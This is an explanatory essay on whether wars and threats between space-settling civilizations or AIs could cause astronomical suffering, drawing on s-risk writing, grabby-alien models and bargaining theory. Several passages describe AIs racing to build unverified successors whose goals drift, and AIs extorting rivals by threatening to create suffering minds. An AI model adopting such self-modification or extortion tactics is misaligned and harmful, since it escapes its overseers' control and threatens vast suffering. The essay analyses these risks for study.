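# Conflict between expanding civilizations in space as a suffering risk

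## What the claim says and who makes it

An expanding civilization is a society or an AI, from Earth or elsewhere, that keeps settling new star systems and using their resources. Nobody has observed one, but some researchers worry about what would happen if two or more competed for the same region of space. The civilizations might go to war, or one might try to win concessions by threatening to do something another finds terrible. Each side would control the energy of many stars, so the minds affected could far outnumber all the people who have ever lived on Earth. The claim is that such a conflict could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and it does not require the conflict to be likely.

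Brian Tomasik and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) recur in this literature. Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, has written since 2011 about how space colonization could multiply it. CLR is a research charity that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI and publishes several of his essays. According to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry, it was founded in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. It announced its present name in March 2020 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

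### Suffering risks, and where conflict falls among them

Dangers of this kind are called s-risks, short for suffering risks. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. "Significant" means relative to the expected future suffering that people can still influence. They contrast s-risk with existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In their example, an event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. This event is an s-risk but not an existential catastrophe, because the unhappy are only one in ten billion and humanity's potential is almost intact.

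Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, instead require that the suffering vastly exceed all that has existed on Earth so far. They cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. A war over a handful of star systems could therefore easily meet their definition. It could still be negligible under the 2016 definition, if one expects enough suffering from other causes across all those galaxies. To meet that stricter definition, conflict has to be large or frequent compared with the other causes.

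*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by how the suffering arises. In an incidental s-risk, the efficient way to reach some goal causes suffering, and whoever pursues the goal either does not care or will not accept a less efficient method to avoid it. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose, for example out of sadism or hatred, or as punishment. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on a great many planets. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying because nobody has found life beyond Earth.

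Baumann classes war as an agential s-risk, partly because combatants may suffer and partly because extreme conflict encourages sadism, tribalism and vengefulness. He adds that the parties to an escalating war might threaten to bring about worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction for CLR, puts conflict between AIs in the same class. An AI might create outcomes its opponent hates as a tactic, even if no AI involved has any interest in suffering for its own sake, so "on purpose" has to cover suffering as a means as well as an end. Conflict could also lead to incidental s-risks. Baumann lists simulations that an AI runs to predict other agents as one example, and rivalry is an obvious motive for running them.

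### Why suffering, and who else should care

Most people who work on s-risks hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating good things. On the milder views DiGiovanni describes, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also produces much more good. On the stricter ones, no amount of good can make up for certain kinds of suffering. A related view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. For someone with any of these views, war in a few galaxies would remain a serious concern even if most galaxies were flourishing.

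As Sotala and Gloor point out, classical utilitarianism counts 10^20 happy lives as being as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad, so a classical utilitarian might accept astronomical suffering for the sake of even more happiness. They would still prefer the same future without the suffering. The suffering is also wrong under rights-based theories, insofar as they include a right not to undergo it. A person unsure which moral theory is correct has reason to favour acts that are right under most theories, and theories differ much less about the badness of agony than about what is positively good.

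That last argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If we are unsure what matters, perhaps we should first make sure that somebody survives to work it out, which would put preventing extinction ahead of preventing s-risks. DiGiovanni reports the reply that futures with s-risks tend to be ones in which human values have already lost control, so the option to reflect and change course is lost there too. The remaining dispute is over priority. In their 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argue that reducing extinction risk is good by your values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering exceeds your exchange rate, the amount of happiness you think it takes to outweigh a unit of suffering. They put the expected ratio above one, "plausibly quite a bit larger", but think a million to one is far too confident. By their estimate, someone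 whose exchange rate is one to one should welcome a human future in space, and can still think war in it is worth preventing. If someone's rate is in the thousands, the prospect of war may decide whether they think that future is worth having.

### What they have written about conflict in space

The direct statements are few and short. Tomasik (2011) writes in one sentence of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, last revised in 2019, that more agents competing for "our future light cone", the region that anything leaving Earth could ever reach, might lead to dangerous outcomes. The sentence is an aside in a calculation about whether humans should settle space to pre-empt less compassionate aliens. DiGiovanni, also in a single sentence, writes that hostile interactions between space-settling agents might pose s-risks from failures of cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists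 Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) goes slightly further. Its list of ways AI could lead to astronomical suffering includes a clash between space-faring civilizations, at least one of them containing many sentient minds, and it adds that such a war would have "vast frontiers of contact".

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has written far more about conflict between AIs in general than about conflict between civilizations in space. Its *Open Research Questions*, an early list now marked as out of date, gave top priority to comparing the suffering that would follow from controlled and uncontrolled AI. By 2021 CLR's first focus area was cooperation and conflict involving transformative AI, according to the plans collected alongside its *Summer Update 2025* (2025). Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists two research streams, neither of them about space: the personas that AI models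 adopt, and safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that are guaranteed to leave none of them worse off. Applying CLR's theory to rival civilizations is an extension of it, and is reasonable only to the extent that AIs, or agents that reason like them, end up running those civilizations.

Tomasik's essay also estimates that if humans or their successors colonize space, there is about a 70% probability that this will cause more suffering than it prevents. The figure covers suffering from all causes, though readers can easily mistake it for an estimate of the danger from conflict alone. The causes he lists are wild animals spread to other planets, sentient simulations, "suffering subroutines" (pieces of a larger computation that resemble pain closely enough to count) and causes he hasn't foreseen. War appears in the list only as one motive for running simulations.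 His main reasoning doesn't depend on conflict either. Life on a planet's surface uses a tiny share of its star's energy, and a space-faring civilization could capture much more and use it to run vastly more minds, which will increase suffering unless very few of them suffer.

The 70% is also not an estimate of whether suffering will outweigh happiness. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives 72% for nearly the same proposition and warns that most of the numbers there are quick intuitive guesses. In *My beliefs*, Stafforini gives 99% to there being more suffering after colonization than before it. Yet he thinks it quite unlikely that suffering will outweigh happiness, because he expects the agents shaping the future to strongly prefer happiness. Though Stafforini is the more optimistic of the two, both think total suffering will probably rise. Neither has estimated how much of the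 rise would come from conflict.

### Simulated wars

Rivalry could cause suffering even before any threats or fighting. Tomasik's example starts from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use. The program simulates many possible continuations, records how they end, and runs more simulations of the moves that have done well so far. The strategy game *Total War: Rome II* uses it to plan campaigns. An AI facing a real adversary might use a much-improved version of the method to simulate real wars.

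The game's simulated actions are too crude to matter morally. Tomasik argues that an AI's simulations would be detailed enough to matter, since it would have to simulate battles in detail to forecast them accurately. If the simulated people think and react as real people would, they may also suffer as real people would. Each decision could require a great many simulated battles, almost none of which would ever be fought in reality. Two civilizations might stay at peace for a billion years because each is deterred by its own forecasts, while all of the killing happens in their simulations.

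Simulation could begin even before civilizations make contact. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might re-run the evolution of life to estimate whether it should expect to meet other civilizations, and DiGiovanni imagines civilizations doing the same to avoid harmful encounters. Either simulation would reproduce the suffering of many generations of animals.

The weak step is the move from accuracy to detail, because detail helps a planner only where it changes the result. When AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches, it relies on a learned estimate of who is winning instead of playing games out to the end. If the outcome of an interstellar war depends mostly on energy, mass and position, a good forecast may need no simulated soldiers. If the real soldiers are machines without feelings, a faithful model of them has no feelings either. Predicting what a rival's leaders will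 concede, or whether they are bluffing, looks harder without modelling something that reasons as they do. The argument is therefore more convincing for simulated decision-makers than for simulated armies. That probably means fewer minds, though an AI could run the same few many times.

### Successors with unverified goals

Competition could also change an AI's goals, an idea Tomasik credits to the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. An AI that controlled Earth and expected no outside competition could redesign itself slowly, checking at each step that the new version kept its goals. But if it expected competition from extraterrestrials, it might be pressured to build more powerful successors before it could verify their goals, and its original goals might be lost after enough rounds of this.

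The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Self-improvement races* describes the mechanism in more detail, though mostly for AIs in general. An AI that accepts changes to itself that will probably work has more to choose from than one that accepts only changes it can prove will work, so it improves faster. Rice's theorem gives this argument some support, because no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property, such as pursuing a particular goal. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, so an AI could restrict itself to changes it can prove safe. But it would then improve more slowly, and in a race the slower party may lose everything. Each competitor therefore has reason to gamble on unproven changes, and the winner may be a successor that none of them wanted.

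Human arms races have the same structure, but the essay predicts that AIs will do worse in one respect. Human rivals mostly share enough values to prefer an enemy's victory to an uncontrolled machine's. Two AIs might have goals so far apart that defeat by the other looks no better than being replaced by a random successor, in which case they would gain little from caution. However, AIs may be better than humans at negotiating an end to the race.

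Drift leads to suffering if concern for others is easy to lose. Tomasik thinks it is, since an arbitrary intelligence need not have any empathy. A compassionate AI that gambles on its successors will probably end up with less compassionate ones, which would use suffering workers or simulations wherever these were convenient. This is mainly a danger to futures that begin well, because an AI that was indifferent from the start has no compassion to lose. It also weakens a common argument for settling space, that a humane AI from Earth should get there first and keep crueller ones out.

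Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the standard assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. An AI that cannot verify its successor has the same reason to hold back as humans building an AI they cannot verify. The race argument works only if the expected rival is threatening enough to outweigh that reason. Aliens that nobody has detected seem to provide much less reason to race than a nearby competitor would.

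### Whether digital minds can suffer

Simulated soldiers and suffering subroutines matter only if a mind running on a computer can suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its essay on prioritizing AI, concedes that its scenarios largely depend on this assumption and that without it a future with AI might contain little suffering. It defends the assumption with functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of what it does rather than what it is made of. It also asks readers to imagine an exact software copy of a person's brain, in a robot body with an expressive face. The copy would plead that it was conscious as convincingly as the original would, and the essay suggests we would have no good grounds for dismissing it.

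DiGiovanni calls the position philosophically controversial. Beckers, in *AAAI*, argues that worries about extreme suffering in AIs rest on problematic philosophical assumptions. A reader who accepts the robot example has granted only that an exact copy of a brain could suffer, and a battle forecast would presumably contain much simpler approximations. Sotala and Gloor consider it a major open question how simple these can be and still suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI will create such minds in huge numbers by accident, but minds that suffer may be rare if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model.

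If digital minds cannot suffer, goal drift could still harm biological creatures, and war between biological civilizations would still be terrible. But far fewer beings could suffer, because the largest population estimates assume minds that run on computers.

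## Whether expanding civilizations would meet and fight

An expanding civilization might meet a rival that began on another world, or its own settlements might diverge until they become rivals. Nobody knows whether there are any aliens to meet, but settlements can diverge even if only one civilization ever spreads. That divergence could also lead to conflict within centuries, whereas conflict with aliens might take hundreds of millions of years to begin.

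### Civilizations with separate origins

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far apart alien civilizations are and when they would meet. The paper defines a "grabby" civilization as one that expands in every direction at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts unless another grabby civilization displaces it. New ones can arise only in space that no grabby civilization controls yet.

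The model offers an explanation for why humanity seems to have arrived early. Suppose life must pass n "hard steps" to reach humanity's level, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing all of them in time then rises as the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. Since 95% of stars outlast the Sun, most advanced life should appear around long-lived stars, far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it should appear after today, unless n is below three and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. But if grabby civilizations soon take all the space, most of that later life will never arise, and humanity no longer looks early.

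The model has three inputs, which are the number of hard steps (n), the rate at which grabby civilizations arise, and the speed at which they expand. The paper estimates n from Earth's history. If all the hard steps happened on Earth, each step and the time left after the last one should take up about equal shares of Earth's roughly 5.4 billion habitable years. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four steps. Life appeared after only about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen. The paper uses six as a middle estimate and treats anything from three to twelve as plausible.

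To estimate how often grabby civilizations appear, they assume that today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a typical date for one to start. They conclude that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none in the sky. Slow expanders would fill patches of our sky much larger than the full moon, whereas a civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its first light does, so few observers see it before it reaches them.

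On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet their first neighbours in about 200 million to 2 billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of such a meeting within 19 million years is 1%. Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens after a meeting. The civilizations might fight over territory or keep peaceful borders.

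*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion is easy to see. The G-HAT survey looked for galaxies glowing with the waste heat of a galaxy-wide civilization and found no obvious cases, but this is much weaker evidence against civilizations that expand quietly. If expansion can be quiet, the empty sky no longer rules out slow expansion. This matters less for conflict than one might expect, because the timing of meetings in the model hardly depends on speed. At half the speed, civilizations would be half as far apart and each would hold an eighth as many galaxies, but the pattern would otherwise be unchanged, and we would meet our neighbours at about the same date.

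Tristan Cook's 2022 replication raises a more serious doubt. Cook put probability distributions on eight parameters and updated them under several rules for reasoning from the fact that we exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers. This favours universes with many civilizations like ours, and Cook finds less than a 0.1% chance under it that we are alone in the observable universe. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in some class. Cook applies this rule to the class of observers in civilizations that have not yet become grabby, and is about 85% confident that our descendants will never meet a grabby civilization. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use this second rule, so Cook's result contradicts theirs.

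The disagreement depends largely on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they cannot, humanity is not early, and there is no early arrival for grabby aliens to explain. If we were certain that they can, grabby neighbours would be likely even under the self-sampling assumption. Cook also objects that Hanson and colleagues compare Earth only with planets of similar lifespan when they estimate the number of hard steps, but with all planets when they judge whether humanity is early. In a later exchange with Hanson, he granted that there are other reasons to expect many hard steps but still found the deadline effect weak.

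Even where Cook expects neighbours, the time until one becomes visible from Earth varies widely. In one of his sample futures, a volume the size of the observable universe contains about 7,000 grabby civilizations, and the median wait is 1.5 billion years. In another, the same volume contains about 150, and the median wait is 20 billion years.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) considers how the presence of nearby alien civilizations should affect decisions today. Riché's "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" is that we should act as if other civilizations will claim most of the resources humanity would have taken, whether or not humanity ever leaves Earth. In a follow-up, his best guess is that they would claim 84% of those resources, or 64% on conservative assumptions.

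These figures rely on a contested view about decisions. Suppose the universe contains exact copies of you, and you count the effects of their choices as effects of your own. Universes where civilizations like ours are common contain more of your copies, so on this view your choice has more effect there and those universes deserve extra weight. Someone who counts only what they cause directly has less reason to accept the hypothesis. The views Riché collects include those of two philosophers. Toby Ord thinks it more likely that we are alone in the region we could affect, while William MacAskill says one could reasonably assign a 90% probability to aliens settling the systems we would otherwise settle.

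If Riché is right, others would take this part of the universe even if humanity stayed on Earth. They would have neighbours too, so there might still be conflict. Humanity's choice would mainly affect who holds the region and what they value.

### One civilization that splits

Phil Torres reaches a pessimistic conclusion even when assuming that no other species can settle space. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), which summarizes a paper in the journal *Futures*, Torres argues that human settlers would adapt to different worlds and redesign their own bodies and minds, eventually becoming separate species with their own languages, institutions and values. Some may doubt that the others are conscious, and so doubt that hurting them matters.

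Distrust between civilizations produces what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. When one side builds defences, the other cannot tell them from preparations for an attack, so it arms too, which seems to confirm the first side's fears. This makes conflict more likely even if both sides want peace.

Within a country, the state can break this spiral because it has enough force to punish whoever attacks. Torres doubts that anything similar could work between stars. The planetary system Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years away, so a call for help from there would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 to arrive. Torres expects deterrence to fail as well. With perhaps billions of species in space, a victim might not know which one to punish, and powerful weapons might leave no survivors to retaliate.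 A peaceful civilization might then strike first because its neighbour could attack one day.

The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) and points out that if no interstellar authority is possible, we cannot rule out a catastrophic war, but it does not follow that one is likely. He also thinks isolation should reduce conflict. People in the situation Hobbes described compete for scarce resources with rivals who can reach them. Colonies 200 light-years apart that share no resources and seldom communicate have little reason to care what the others do. That seems right for distant colonies with room to grow, but it gives little reason to expect peace among several factions around one star.

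The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres attributes the motives of biological beings to postbiological ones. Aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin came from natural selection. A society of uploaded minds would have no genes to pass on and could copy its members easily, so Ćirković expects it to lose these drives. He grants that divergent goals and ideologies can also cause conflict, but he thinks anyone who expects them to cause wars has to show that they would.

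This argument addresses aggression better than fear. Two parties with no desire for violence can still arm against each other if each has something to protect, as a machine with goals does, and neither can tell what the other intends. Selection can also happen without genes. Hanson and colleagues note that groups that expand come to hold most of the territory, whatever their individual members want. If groups that guard their territory also keep more of it, some of the traits Ćirković expects postbiological beings to lose could return.

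Ćirković makes a stronger point about distance, objecting that Torres treats every kind of settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system, and years or decades between neighbouring stars. He considers the longer delays comparable to those that ancient empires lived with, especially if people come to live much longer. He argues that only delays of millennia or more would have the consequences Torres describes. If so, a common authority might hold together a cluster of nearby stars but not a galaxy.

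A civilization could also send AI monitors with every group of settlers to stop them from doing what it has forbidden, an idea the researcher Lukas Finnveden mentions. He expects very capable AIs to exist long before interstellar settlement gets far, leaving plenty of time to work out such arrangements, provided people first learn to make AIs that reliably do what they intend. Monitors might prevent a split within the civilization from turning violent, but they would not protect against aliens, because aliens would not have agreed to carry them.

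### Whether attack would pay

Even a frightened or greedy civilization has little reason to attack if it expects to lose. Ćirković gives several reasons why plunder between stars would fail. The attacker has to move its forces across light-years, while the defender can draw on a whole planetary system. A desperate defender can destroy whatever the attacker came for, apart from the star itself. The attacker could also take any of billions of undefended stars instead.

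The last of these reasons would be weakest when civilizations met, which is when it would matter most. In the grabby aliens model, they meet because they have used up the free space between them, so few undefended stars would be left along the border. Civilizations might also have motives other than plunder. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg, a futurist, imagines a civilization that cares only about preventing suffering. Such a civilization would have a reason to take resources from a neighbour that was happy on average but still contained a great deal of pain.

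Sandberg thinks the chance of war rises and falls as distance increases. In Earth orbit everything is close and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target time to move. As civilizations learn to travel between stars, whole planetary systems may come within easy reach again, but war across a galaxy might take too long to organize. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe carries regions apart until not even a signal can cross between them, so he expects peace there. Two grabby civilizations that meet are within reach of each other at the border, though much of their territory further back may be safe.

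Finnveden gives a more specific reason to think that space is defence-dominant, meaning that defending takes fewer resources than attacking. To destroy something far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area, for example with a narrow laser beam or a precisely aimed rock, but the defender can keep moving the target unpredictably. An attacker ten light-years from a habitat sees where it was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to get there. If the habitat changed its speed by one metre per second just after the light the attacker sees had left it, the beam would miss by about 630,000 kilometres, more than the distance from Earth to the Moon.

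Finnveden stresses that this is a single argument and that he is not very confident in it. He puts the chance that space warfare favours the attacker below 50%. Dodging also has limits, because planets and stars move along predictable paths and a guided weapon can correct its aim on the way.

He was replying to Jordan Stone (2025), who expects destruction to win in the end, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Stone observes that countries took thousands of years to build and that nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. His main example of a weapon with no defence is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It may be impossible, or impossible to trigger, but if someone could trigger it, dodging would be useless. Finnveden shares this worry, though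 he thinks an advanced civilization could probably find and destroy self-replicating weapons, another of Stone's examples, before they grew too strong.

Conquest between stars therefore looks unattractive on known physics, with a serious exception if vacuum decay turns out to be usable. But strong defences protect only a civilization's own territory. They do not stop a rival from creating something terrible within the rival's own borders, which is enough to carry out some threats.

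### Whether to settle space before aliens do

If humans are more compassionate than most aliens, the prospect of alien rivals may also be a reason to settle the available space first. Tomasik tests this idea by assigning a value of -1 to the suffering caused by aliens settling our region and -0.5 to the suffering caused by a humane civilization from Earth. If humane values are sure to stay in control, settling space is better whenever the probability P that aliens would otherwise come is above 0.5.

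However, humane values might lose control to a rogue AI or through goal drift encouraged by competition. Tomasik puts the probability of this at one half, which he suspects is too low, and assumes that the result would be as bad as alien settlement. The expected value of settling space is then 0.5 × -1 + 0.5 × -0.5 = -0.75, while that of staying home is -P, where P is the probability that aliens would come. Settling is better only if P exceeds 0.75. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident because we know so little about why we see no aliens.

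The threshold changes if a rogue AI would be better or worse than the average alien civilization. When Tomasik assumes that a rogue AI causes no suffering, and that aliens lose control to one as often as humans do, settling still requires P to be above 0.5. He also doubts the starting values, because minds that humans create might resemble our own more closely than alien minds do, and so contain more of what we would recognize as suffering. In that case, settlement from Earth could be worse than settlement by aliens.

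None of these versions includes a cost for conflict. The following extension is an illustration and not part of Tomasik's essay. Suppose that if aliens exist and humans settle space anyway, the two sides' wars and threats add suffering of size c, on the scale where alien settlement of the region counts as 1. Settling space then causes expected harm of 0.75 + cP, and staying home causes P. Settling is better only if

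P > 0.75 / (1 - c).

If a conflict caused a tenth as much suffering as alien settlement (c = 0.1), the threshold would rise from 0.75 to about 0.83. If it caused a quarter as much (c = 0.25), the threshold would reach 1, so settling first would be no better even if aliens were certain to come. If humane values had an 80% chance of losing control instead of 50%, the threshold would already reach 1 at c = 0.1.

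Nobody has estimated c. It should count only the conflict that human settlement adds, so it would be small if the aliens would have fought other neighbours over the same region anyway. It could be negative if humans caused less conflict than whoever would have settled there instead.

Estimates of P lie on both sides of the threshold. If Ord is right that we are probably alone, P is below one half and there is no case for pre-emption, even if c is zero. If P is 90%, which MacAskill considers reasonable, there is a case for pre-emption only if c is below about 0.17. Cook finds that P is close to 1 under the self-indication assumption, and the decision then depends almost entirely on how badly two civilizations would treat each other once they met.

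## How bargaining fails and threats cause suffering

If two civilizations fought, the war would destroy things that both could have used. They would do better to divide the disputed region without fighting, roughly as the war would have divided it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why human states that understand this ever fight.

Fearon's example of splitting $100 applies equally well to a region of space worth 100. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning the whole region in a war, and each loses 20 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each side, so both do better with any division that gives each of them more than 30, which means one side's share can be anything between 30 and 70. More generally, if A wins with probability p, and the fighting causes A and B losses equal to fractions a and b of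 what is at stake, A's share can be anything between p − a and p + b. The width of this bargaining range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided. Space should be easy to divide, since it contains billions of separate star systems.

### Private information

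The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are too optimistic about winning. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, each expects 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 from war and refuses anything less, but no division of 100 gives both sides 60. If each thinks its chance is 65%, each would accept 45, so a deal is still possible.

Rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds of winning a war, so Fearon attributes disagreements about those odds to private information. Each side could share what it knows, but exaggerating its strength may get it a better deal, and revealing its plans may ruin them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not have corrected the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

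War can also start when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A knows that the odds are even but is unsure how much a war would harm B. There is a 75% chance that the harm would be 40, in which case B would let A take up to 90. There is a 25% chance that it would be only 10, in which case B would fight over anything above 60. B would accept a demand for 60 in either case. If A demands 90, there is a 75% chance that B accepts and a 25% chance of a war worth 30 to A, for an average of 75. A therefore does best to demand 90 and accept a one-in-four risk of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing how much a war would harm it, because it would claim the harm was low whether or not that was true.

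These failures can happen even when all parties are intelligent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes such failures between AI systems to their incentives and concludes that more capable AIs may not avoid them by default.

### Agreements nobody can enforce

Two sides with no secrets from each other may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Suppose the odds are even today, but A is growing faster and will soon have a 90% chance of winning. War is worth 30 to B today (50 − 20) but will then be worth −10 (10 − 20), so A will be able to take the whole region without a fight. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave B 40, but nothing would force A to keep it later, so B attacks while it still has an even chance.

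Powell (2006), who extended Fearon's analysis, finds a similar problem in disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A star system that made a good base for attacking its neighbours could cause the same problem.

A large advantage from striking first can also rule out peace. If whoever attacks first wins three times in four, each side expects 75 − 20 = 55 from a surprise attack, and no division of the 100 gives both of them 55. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars between states, but thinks smaller advantages make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. This problem should matter less in space if defenders have the advantage there.

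In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to a war between AIs and humans, where he expects power to shift quickly because AI capabilities can increase suddenly. Two ancient civilizations that had both reached the limits of technology would have less reason to fear sudden growth. Goldstein is also concerned that AIs and humans may lack shared boundaries that would limit a war. Human enemies can agree to spare cities, for example, but an AI may not have cities. This problem could be worse between aliens, because species that evolved on different worlds might share very few such conventions.

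### Incompatible demands

Even when both parties would accept a range of deals, they have to agree on one. A might consider an equal split fair, while B thinks shares should depend on population or on who arrived first. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists different notions of fairness and incompatible hawkish commitments among the reasons intelligent agents may fail to cooperate.

Suppose A has committed to fight rather than accept less than 60, and B has committed to fight rather than accept less than 55. They will fight, although both would have preferred any division in the range. Each had a sensible reason to commit, because whoever commits first to a large share leaves the other to choose between a small share and a war. Both are therefore tempted to commit before they know what the other has done.

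### What advanced AIs could do about it

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series for CLR, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply this theory to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs with broadly human abilities or better. The series is about AIs in general, not specifically those in space. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues that private information, inability to commit and failures of coordination explain nearly every war between rational agents that all of them would have preferred to avoid.

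AIs may have better ways than states do to keep bargaining from failing. An AI could give its rival a copy of itself to inspect. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the two sides could have copies inspect each other and report only what the bargain required. To bind themselves to a treaty, they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

If these methods worked perfectly, they would prevent wars caused by private information. They would also solve most commitment problems, since each side could check that the other was built to keep its word. Agents could still make incompatible commitments, because they must sometimes commit before they can learn what others have committed to. Partial progress could make things worse. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make and carry out more threats.

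Clifton gives two reasons why AIs might not use these remedies soon after AGI arrives. They may learn to start wars before they learn to inspect one another, and an AI that stops to make itself transparent may fall behind its rivals. Neither reason seems important for civilizations that meet hundreds of millions of years later, unless their AIs made lasting commitments early on. Clifton's third reason applies to civilizations in the far future. A civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computing power, and might still be unable to verify that the details were genuine.

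Distance also makes arms treaties harder to enforce. If two capitals are ten light-years apart, a side that broke an arms treaty would have at least twenty years before any response to an inspector's report arrived. Inspectors could act sooner if they were armed and didn't need permission from home, but each side would then have to accept a foreign garrison, or a jointly built enforcer, throughout its territory.

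Delay also makes incompatible commitments more likely. If both capitals commit within the same ten years, neither can know what the other has done. Expanding civilizations might fix their policies long before first contact. Clifton suggests building exceptions into commitments. For example, an agent could demand 60 but switch to a second bargaining procedure if that demand conflicts with the other side's commitment. This could work across any distance, but only if both sides had chosen compatible procedures without consulting each other.

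### How a threat leads to suffering

A threat is a commitment to do something the target doesn't want unless the target gives something up. For example, a civilization that wants resources and is indifferent to suffering might neighbor one that cares about suffering a great deal. Without invading anyone, the indifferent civilization could threaten to create vast numbers of minds in agony on its own computers.

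Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a smaller example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. She chooses this threat because their suffering matters so much to Bob and takes so few resources to cause, and she need not dislike animals to make it.

Extortion by threatening to make strangers suffer can only work on a civilization that cares about them, so nobody would try it on a civilization of indifferent machines. The danger is greatest where compassionate and indifferent civilizations live side by side.

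Suppose a threatener demands 5 units of resources from a target that considers the threatened harm as bad as losing 10. The target would rather hand over the 5 than see the threat carried out. But if it refuses, the threatener would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. A threatener that could still change its mind would back down, and a target that knew this would refuse. The threat therefore works only if the threatener has bound itself in advance to carry it out, for example by building a machine that will act automatically. If the target still refuses, perhaps because it thinks the machine is a bluff or because it has already committed itself never to give in, the minds suffer and both civilizations lose.

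With these numbers, a threat benefits the threatener on average if the target has more than a one-in-six chance of giving in. If a threatener had many targets and only a fifth of them gave in, it would still gain slightly overall while carrying out four of every five threats. It would gain more if it could predict which targets would refuse and avoid threatening them.

### Never giving in

If threateners know that a civilization always refuses to give in, they have nothing to gain by threatening it. States sometimes follow a similar policy. Fearon suggests that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, and mentions Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union.

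Refusing to give in makes the target worse off when it fails to deter a threat. In the example above, the target loses 10 if the threat is carried out and 5 if it gives in, so a policy of refusal helps it only if the policy prevents more than half of the threats. To be deterred, the threatener has to learn of the policy and believe it before committing itself. Even then, it may go ahead to frighten a third party or because it wants to harm the target for its own sake. Clifton thinks pure spite unlikely, but notes that training AIs to outperform their opponents, rather than just to do well, could produce milder forms. Mild spite also makes ordinary war more likely. If each side in Fearon's example took satisfaction worth 10 in the damage the war did to the other, its net loss from fighting would fall from 20 to 10 and the bargaining range would shrink from 30–70 to 40–60.

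It can also be unclear what counts as a threat. "Give us 60 or we fight" is extortion if the fair share is 50, but a modest demand if the fair share is 65. Two civilizations that both refuse to give in to extortion, but disagree about what is fair, could each see the other as the extortionist and go to war rather than concede.

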